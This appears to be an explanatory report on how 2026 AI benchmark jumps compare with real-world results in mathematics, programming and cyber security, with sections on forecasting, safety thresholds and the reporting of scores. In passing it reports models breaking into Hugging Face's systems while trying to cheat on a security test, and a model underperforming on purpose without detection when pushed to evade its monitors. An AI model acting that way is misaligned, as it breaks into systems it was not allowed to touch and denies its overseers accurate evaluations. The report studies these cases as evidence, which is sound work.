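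## Does a jump show up in real work?

The jump in mathematics did show up in real work. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% in the same year that AI settled some of the field's best-known open problems. In programming, useful results lagged behind the scores until at least early 2026. In computer security, benchmark scores jumped for one skill, while the most detailed outside data are about a different one.

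### Proofs of open problems

FrontierMath's problems already have answers, so solving an open problem is a stricter test. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list both among the year's main results.

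In October, OpenAI reported 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

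Ordinary research changed too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors being more willing to mention AI.

These results prove that the ability exists, but they don't show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The 372 results could have come from 500 attempted problems or from 50,000. Companies often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance either, although OpenAI says almost all of the 372 came from a single agent and a single prompt.

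The choice of problems also matters. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, writes that many of those AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. By contrast, mathematicians had written numerous papers about the unit distance conjecture.

### A fixed list and a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős shows how many problems a model fails to solve as well as how many it solves. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult from the 652 on his site that were still open. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

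Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. The Wilson interval for Astra's score runs from about 1% to 10%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score may well be higher now.

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Each solution cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384, so the standard budget would have cut them all off. The larger budgets didn't help with the remaining problems, where all 172 attempts failed. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

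A score of 3% doesn't contradict the announcements or the 94% on FrontierMath. People had been trying AI on Erdős problems for more than a year before Bloom made his selection, so the ones that models could already solve were no longer open. Other new benchmarks start with low scores because of the same kind of filtering.

The requirement to use Lean also lowers the score. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the disproof relies on a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

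First Proof (2026), another fixed test, accepts ordinary written proofs. It gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers. Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Astra scored 3% on one set of research problems and 70% on another, a month apart.

High scores on FrontierMath therefore reliably predicted success on research problems with short solutions, but were much worse at predicting the chance of solving any particular famous problem on a small budget.

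### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, but it slowed them down. A larger trial began in August 2025, and METR (2026) compares the results:

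| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others.

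METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much faster.

### Would the project accept the code?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three projects. Most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

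The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

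Higher test scores did not always mean more accepted patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better in quality, which the tests don't measure.

Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. That difference is weak evidence, because its standard error is 5.5 points and the difference mostly disappears among models that held the record at release. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

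### Estimates for newer models

The newest model in the merge study dates from September 2025. Evidence about later models suggests much larger gains, but it comes from rough estimates rather than controlled trials.

METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks in 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, and the study's author believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

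Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. In October, Epoch AI reported that leading models could not yet automate AI research and development, based on its new benchmark, InnovationEval.

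### Security flaws after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly test exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found no public, unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

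There is plenty of outside data on finding flaws. Software makers and researchers publish the flaws they find in a public register, with a severity rating for most of them. Among 21 major organisations, Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490. The figures for all organisations, from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), also rose steeply:

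| Period | High- and critical-severity reports per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 |

The dates show when organisations published the flaws, which may be long after they found them. Reporting habits also affect the totals. For example, the Linux project began registering thousands of older bug fixes after it joined the system in 2024.

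Epoch AI considers it almost certain that flaws had become easier to find, but cautions that people were also looking harder. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in model use to organisations that searched their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

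The programming library curl is a small test of whether a jump shows up in real work, because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few serious flaws left to find.

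For exploitation, real events support the benchmark results more directly. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The models combined at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI.

Greater ability did not immediately mean more harm to the public. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase in such incidents between polls in June and September. The polls do not cover later in the autumn or attacks on companies.

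### Why a high score may save little time

A benchmark task has a clear goal and an automatic grader. At work, somebody usually has to explain the task, check the result and redo it if it is wrong. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

average time with AI = c + (1 − p) × t

AI saves time only if p is greater than c / t, where p is the chance that the result is usable, t is the time a person needs to do the task alone, and c is the time they spend instructing the model and checking its work.

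Suppose a task takes 60 minutes alone, and instructing and checking take 20. AI then saves time only if more than a third of its results are usable. The table applies this to a rise in test scores from 23% to 80%, like the one on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Share of passing results that are usable | Average time at 23% | Average time at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Half, as in the merge study | 73 minutes | 56 minutes |

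In the first row, the jump cuts the time by more than half. In the second, it turns a slowdown into a saving of only four minutes compared with working alone. This may help explain why models slowed developers down in METR's first trial, even though the best models at the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified.

Checking results takes much more work in some fields than in others. A computer can check a Lean proof, and a working attack confirms that a security flaw is real. In both fields, one success is valuable even after many failures, as long as somebody can pay for the attempts. In most programming work, a person has to read every patch. People have become the bottleneck even in security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

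Benchmark tasks are also short. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that engineers expected 39% of the benchmark's 500 tasks to take less than 15 minutes and only three to take more than four hours. Longer jobs give a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. Even on short jobs, a model that succeeds once may fail the same task on another try.

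Real work also depends on information that nobody has written down. According to OpenAI, the bug reports and patches behind coding benchmarks often came out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors. Benchmark makers leave out most of that context and keep the tasks that still make sense without it, so the remaining tasks are clearer than ordinary requests.

### When usefulness runs ahead of the score

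A score can also badly underestimate a model's ability when the harness limits the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move.

Some harnesses can also improve faster than the ones evaluators use. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in programming between April and December 2025 came from two coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's tests missed it. This example is hard to interpret because a major update to Claude Code arrived alongside a new model, Opus 4.5. METR has also researched how different harnesses affect its time horizons, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

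Errors in a benchmark can hide progress in the same way. In April 2026, the best score on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, which then had many faulty items, was about 40%. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, several weeks before the corrected version appeared with a top score of 88%. The disproof was an earlier sign of AI's mathematical ability than the score jump, although it came from an internal model that may have been stronger than any on the leaderboard.

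## What should a jump change in forecasts and safety decisions?

A jump should change a forecast only to the extent that it was unexpected. Since 2025, the largest jumps have surprised most forecasters, so routinely discounting them has made forecasts worse. Safety decisions depend less on surprise than on how likely a dangerous ability is and how much harm it could do. A jump can therefore justify temporary precautions before anyone knows what caused it.

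### How far a result can move a belief

Bayes' rule makes the principle exact:

P(H | result) = P(H) × P(result | H) / P(result)

P(H) is the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the result, P(result | H) is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and P(result) is the overall probability they assigned to the result. Since P(result | H) cannot exceed 1, the result can multiply their belief in the hypothesis by at most 1 / P(result). A result they considered 80% likely can multiply it by at most 1.25, while one they considered 7% likely can multiply it by up to about 14. The actual change may be much smaller. For example, a surprising score caused by a faulty grader is not evidence of ability.

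Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The result was impressive but provided little new information about what AI could do. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares these problems with ones AI had already solved, using difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated 5 to 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in a US competition, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the 2025 olympiad could not have revealed a moderate improvement on those earlier results.

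Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models solved the five problems with a single submission and no logical gaps. The medals were also more surprising to anyone who hadn't followed the earlier tests.

In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks on that year's olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that the blogger had predicted in January, with about 80% confidence, that AI would solve the hardest problem. For that forecaster, the perfect scores were only weak evidence of anything new.

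### What forecasters got wrong

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most had been too low:

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
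| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem (median of a 2024 survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none.

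Todd gives two main reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly a score rises through the middle of the scale when progress is steady. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

A simple extrapolation from the right starting point would have done much better on FrontierMath. The best score was about 2% in November 2024, and GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025. A straight line through these two points in log-odds reaches 95% in September 2026. The November starting point is easy to choose in hindsight, but OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% by the start of 2025, and a line from there to GPT-5 would have been almost flat.

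The corrected problems make Todd's error look larger. The forecast was for the original FrontierMath, and the 94% comes from the corrected version. If between a third and 43% of the original problems were impossible, the same model would have scored about 54% to 63% on the original set, reducing the error from 62 percentage points to between 22 and 31. Some error would remain, because the best score had passed the forecast of 32% by the end of 2025, before the correction. Todd also predicted 97% for 2030. The best score came within three points of that more than three years early, but only because the correction had raised the highest achievable score.

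### A limit on current models is not a forecast

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the previous doubling, so more runs would not have helped much. To get to 70%, Epoch AI added the results of other models and a guess at what all the models would gain from further attempts.

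This described existing models, though someone could easily have read it as a prediction of slow progress. The same article repeated a projection that a new model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. The best score was 52% on the original problems in April and 87% on the corrected ones in June, so the projection was reasonable, although 70% was probably above the ceiling of the original test.

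### A software forecast that aged in weeks

On 14 January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted that the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The best time horizon then was about five hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its follow-up, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), calls the January forecast much too conservative and raises the guess to over 100 hours.

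The new estimate alone did not justify such a large change, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Nobody can now score the January forecast properly, because almost all of its range is above what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

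### Should forecasters still discount jumps?

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an earlier online post, also urged caution about score jumps. It argued that nobody could reliably say what a higher score would mean for other mathematics, because models that scored 32% on FrontierMath were still very bad at olympiad problems. Those weak olympiad results were a good reason to doubt what the score meant, but they didn't suggest it would stop rising.

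Forecasters can discount a jump for specific changes in measurement, such as a corrected answer key or a new harness, and estimate the effect of each by re-scoring. Discounting the jump further just because it looks too large is hard to defend. A well-calibrated forecaster cannot predict which way the next result will move the forecast, so someone who has had to raise their forecast several times in a row is probably still too low.

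The record is less one-sided than Todd's table suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a security benchmark, by 20 points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Many of the misses in Todd's table also came from the same doubt about whether the faster trend would last, so they are not independent evidence of a lasting bias.

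A jump on one task should not raise every other forecast by the same amount. By August, AI was reaching the milestones on Planned Obsolescence's list 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But Planned Obsolescence did not mechanically raise its probability of fully automated AI research, because the milestones had to be easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding.

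### A low score cannot rule out a dangerous ability

Safety researchers use benchmarks to check whether a model has a dangerous ability. Success on a sound test shows that it does, but failure may only mean that the test did not bring the ability out, as when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a harness that discarded its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a "lower bound" because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal greater ability.

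A model can also score below its ability. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. More commonly, models score lower because they refuse dangerous questions. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions about practical knowledge for making biological weapons, below the expert baseline of 80%. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper estimate and treats Astra as having "High" biological capability, the second-highest of its risk levels.

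This correction can also create a false jump. Astra refused more often than earlier models, so some of its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training rather than greater biological ability.

### A saturated test loses its upper limit

To estimate the length of the longest task a model can handle, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model fails. If the model solves nearly every task, the results still give a lower bound on that length but hardly any upper bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

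Even below that length, the estimates had become sensitive to individual tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker explains that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. Harder tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more.

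A saturated test can confirm that a model has passed a low threshold, even if it can't rule out that the model has passed a high one. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to show whether the model had reached that threshold. But it was good evidence that the model could do five-hour tasks about half the time, so a four-hour threshold would have worked.

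### ExploitBench and Astra's "Critical" rating

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix. The grader checks for 16 steps towards full control, and a model gets full credit if any of five attempts reaches the end.

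Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, while Sol scored 78.5%. The perfect score doesn't measure how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test, and contamination may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had received, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead.

OpenAI then built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, well ahead of Sol, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The drop from 100% does not measure contamination, because the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes these results as rates of full success, whereas the original test gives partial credit.

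On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". A model meets this threshold if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

ExploitBench cannot establish either, because it supplies the flaw and tests one component of a browser. Other evidence is closer to the definition:

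| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Must the model find flaws itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | No |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% (later revised to 11.5%) | No, but Astra also found and used two unknown flaws |
| Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Yes |
| FrontierCyber, by the security firm Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | Often |
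| OpenAI's expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system | Working attacks on both | No result published | Yes |

The expert-led tests match the definition best. Staff supervised Astra for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

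OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents ExploitBench as "one example" of the evidence for the "Critical" rating, without saying how much each piece of evidence counted. The benchmark probably mattered little, since the rating would have much the same support without it. It is harder to tell whether the other evidence covers "many" well-protected systems, because OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. The outside results confirm a large improvement, but the rating also required judgement.

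### When to act before the cause is known

A precaution is worth taking if:

p × B > C

A developer should take a precaution when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the losses it causes. If the dangerous ability is real, suppose the precaution would prevent harm 50 times as large as those losses. The developer should then act at any probability above 2% that the ability is real. The case for acting early is strongest when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and the precaution is temporary. A permanent restriction causes greater losses, so it needs better evidence.

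OpenAI followed roughly this order. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating. Twenty-five days before it confirmed the rating, it tightened its controls and paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. It used part of those 25 days to gather the evidence it lacked.

The probability p should reflect everything known about a model, not just the latest surprise. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, an Epoch AI analyst argued that the break-in should not have been very surprising, because earlier evaluations had shown similar abilities, but also warned that wider access could lead to many more such attacks. An expected result may call for action even if it barely changes a forecast, especially if nobody acted on the earlier evidence.

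The cause of a jump also matters differently for safety than for forecasting:

| Cause | Effect on forecasts | Effect on safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| More able model | Raises them if the gain was unexpected | The new model may need stronger safeguards |
| Better harness | Raises them for complete systems more than for models | Older models may be dangerous in the same harness |
| Corrected test | Shows that earlier scores were too low | Models already in use may need a new assessment |
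| Contamination | Little change | Remembered attacks can still work on systems that nobody has updated |
| Chance | Little change after a repeat | Repeat the test before adopting lasting measures |

Acting on a false jump can waste computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being watched. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. These delays were partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't be attributed to the Astra warning alone.

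Safety restrictions also burden users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, and it initially limited Astra's advanced security features to a small group of testers. This delayed defenders' access to a useful tool. The delay had no benefit if the jump was false, but if it was real, the delay gave OpenAI time to make the model harder for attackers to misuse.

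## How should a jump be reported?

On 3 September 2026, within hours of publishing its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed scores on five benchmarks without announcing the changes. Some of them made Astra look better compared with its rivals, and two days later most of the changed scores were back at their original values. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had corrected mistakes, replaced one chance result with another, or chosen the most flattering runs. Publishing a few facts alongside each score would have prevented most of this confusion.

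### Eight changed scores

Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from archived copies of OpenAI's post. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The company would not say why it had withdrawn the post, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark scores. The last column shows the scores in OpenAI's post on 5 September.

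| Score | First version | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026 flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
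| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what the available models could do.

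Chance could explain the FrontierMath changes. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems, and Sol's is a difference of one. But if two runs differ only by chance, their average is a better estimate than either run alone, so chance is not a good reason to replace one figure with the other.

Sol has two ExploitBench scores, 11.5% and 5.5%, and OpenAI's two explanations for them support different scores. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer score. A footnote in the post instead attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns that customers using maximum effort would not face, which would make 11.5% fairer. Astra's lead is 33.5 points using the 5.5% score and 27.5 points using the 11.5% score.

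### Correction or selection?

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a jump might be the result of "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items. That number matters because a fall from 4.2% to 2% on a test with 200 items is about four fewer errors, which could easily be chance. On a test with 5,000 items, it would be 110 fewer errors, which chance could not easily explain.

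Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. The model version, settings, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. Chen proposed that companies explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

Both views could be right, because even honest corrections can bias the results if a developer looks for problems only when a score is disappointing. Suppose a developer re-runs a test whenever its model scores below its true average, and publishes the second score whatever it is. Half the time, the first score is above average and stands. The other half, an average score replaces a low one. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of σ and follow a normal distribution, the published score will on average be too high by:

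bias = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

If a developer re-runs its own model's test only when the score looks low, and reports the second score, its results are biased upward. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the bias averages 1.6 points. If the developer also re-runs rivals' tests only when their scores look high, the two biases together widen its apparent lead by 3.2 points on average, even though it never picks the better of two runs. Re-running every model under the same rule removes this bias from the comparison.

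OpenAI's launch post reports Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% and discloses that its scores are the best at any effort setting. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%. ARC Prize's results with the Provider Adapter were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched from one setting to the other. Choosing the best setting added little, since the average over all six was 98.3%, but readers can work that out only because ARC Prize published all six scores.

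### Labels, change logs and conflicts of interest

OpenAI's results table puts Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two scores came from a different harness. ARC Prize publishes the results of its two harnesses in separate, labelled columns, which makes it much harder to mistake scores from different harnesses for comparable ones.

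The main cost of ARC Prize's approach comes from the second run. Testing Astra at all six effort settings in both harnesses cost about $358,500, more than many evaluators could afford.

Other useful details take almost no effort to report, yet ARC Prize's announcement omits the number of games, the number of runs and any margin of error. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that read scientific papers, notes that SWE-bench and several other influential agent benchmarks also gave scores without confidence intervals, partly because each run is expensive. But evaluators don't need a new run to estimate the error due to the choice of items. *FlyAOC* does this by repeatedly drawing random samples of items from finished runs and recalculating the score.

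A dated change log takes just as little work. Epoch AI's log for FrontierMath gives the date of version 2, the number of problems corrected and removed, and a link to version 1. A similar log under OpenAI's table, with the old score, the new score and the reason for each change, would have done what Chen proposed. It would not prevent selective re-running, but readers could see whether most changes favoured one company.

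Epoch AI also publishes a conflict-of-interest statement about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. Such a statement would have been useful in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where earlier models scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding secret until the day of the announcement. A statement gives readers a reason to check whether other companies' models improved too, although it cannot show whether the funding affected the score.

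It also matters who ran each test. Forlini writes that developers usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, but OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, according to a footnote in its post. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used Opus 5's answer instead, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 is really a combined score for the two models.

### Audits of the test

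Some problems are in the benchmark itself, so even a perfectly documented run would not reveal them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should include the results of manual reviews, any requirements that the tests enforce but the instructions omit, the checks for leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it should also include a separate score for them.

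This rule would have revealed the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. A thorough audit is expensive, though. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that OpenAI's filter had flagged, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took one hour at $50 an hour, the reviews would cost $71,500.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the audit's findings but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can tell only that Mythos 5 solved between 70% and 100% of the tasks the engineers considered sound. A list of the broken tasks, combined with the model's result on each task, would give the exact figure.

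Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders cannot verify or interpret a gain like this.

### Records of every run

Evaluators need to keep a record of every run, because an audit of the items does not expose selective re-running. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones.

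It also recommends choosing prompts and settings on one group of items and reporting the score on another. It suggests starting with 20% to 30% of the items reserved for the final score. This prevents evaluators from selecting settings that happen to suit the final items, but it makes scores on small benchmarks much less precise. On FrontierMath Tier 4, only 8 to 12 problems would remain, and with 12, the standard error of a score around 83% would rise from about 6 points to 11. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this loss because developers can adjust their systems on the 25 public games before ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private ones.

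### Standards exist, but few results meet them

The hallucination test was reported without an item count, which would have failed a standard published a year earlier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. The list includes the number of items, the exact model version, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and expect the standard to be easy to extend to other fields. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that they gave many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few.

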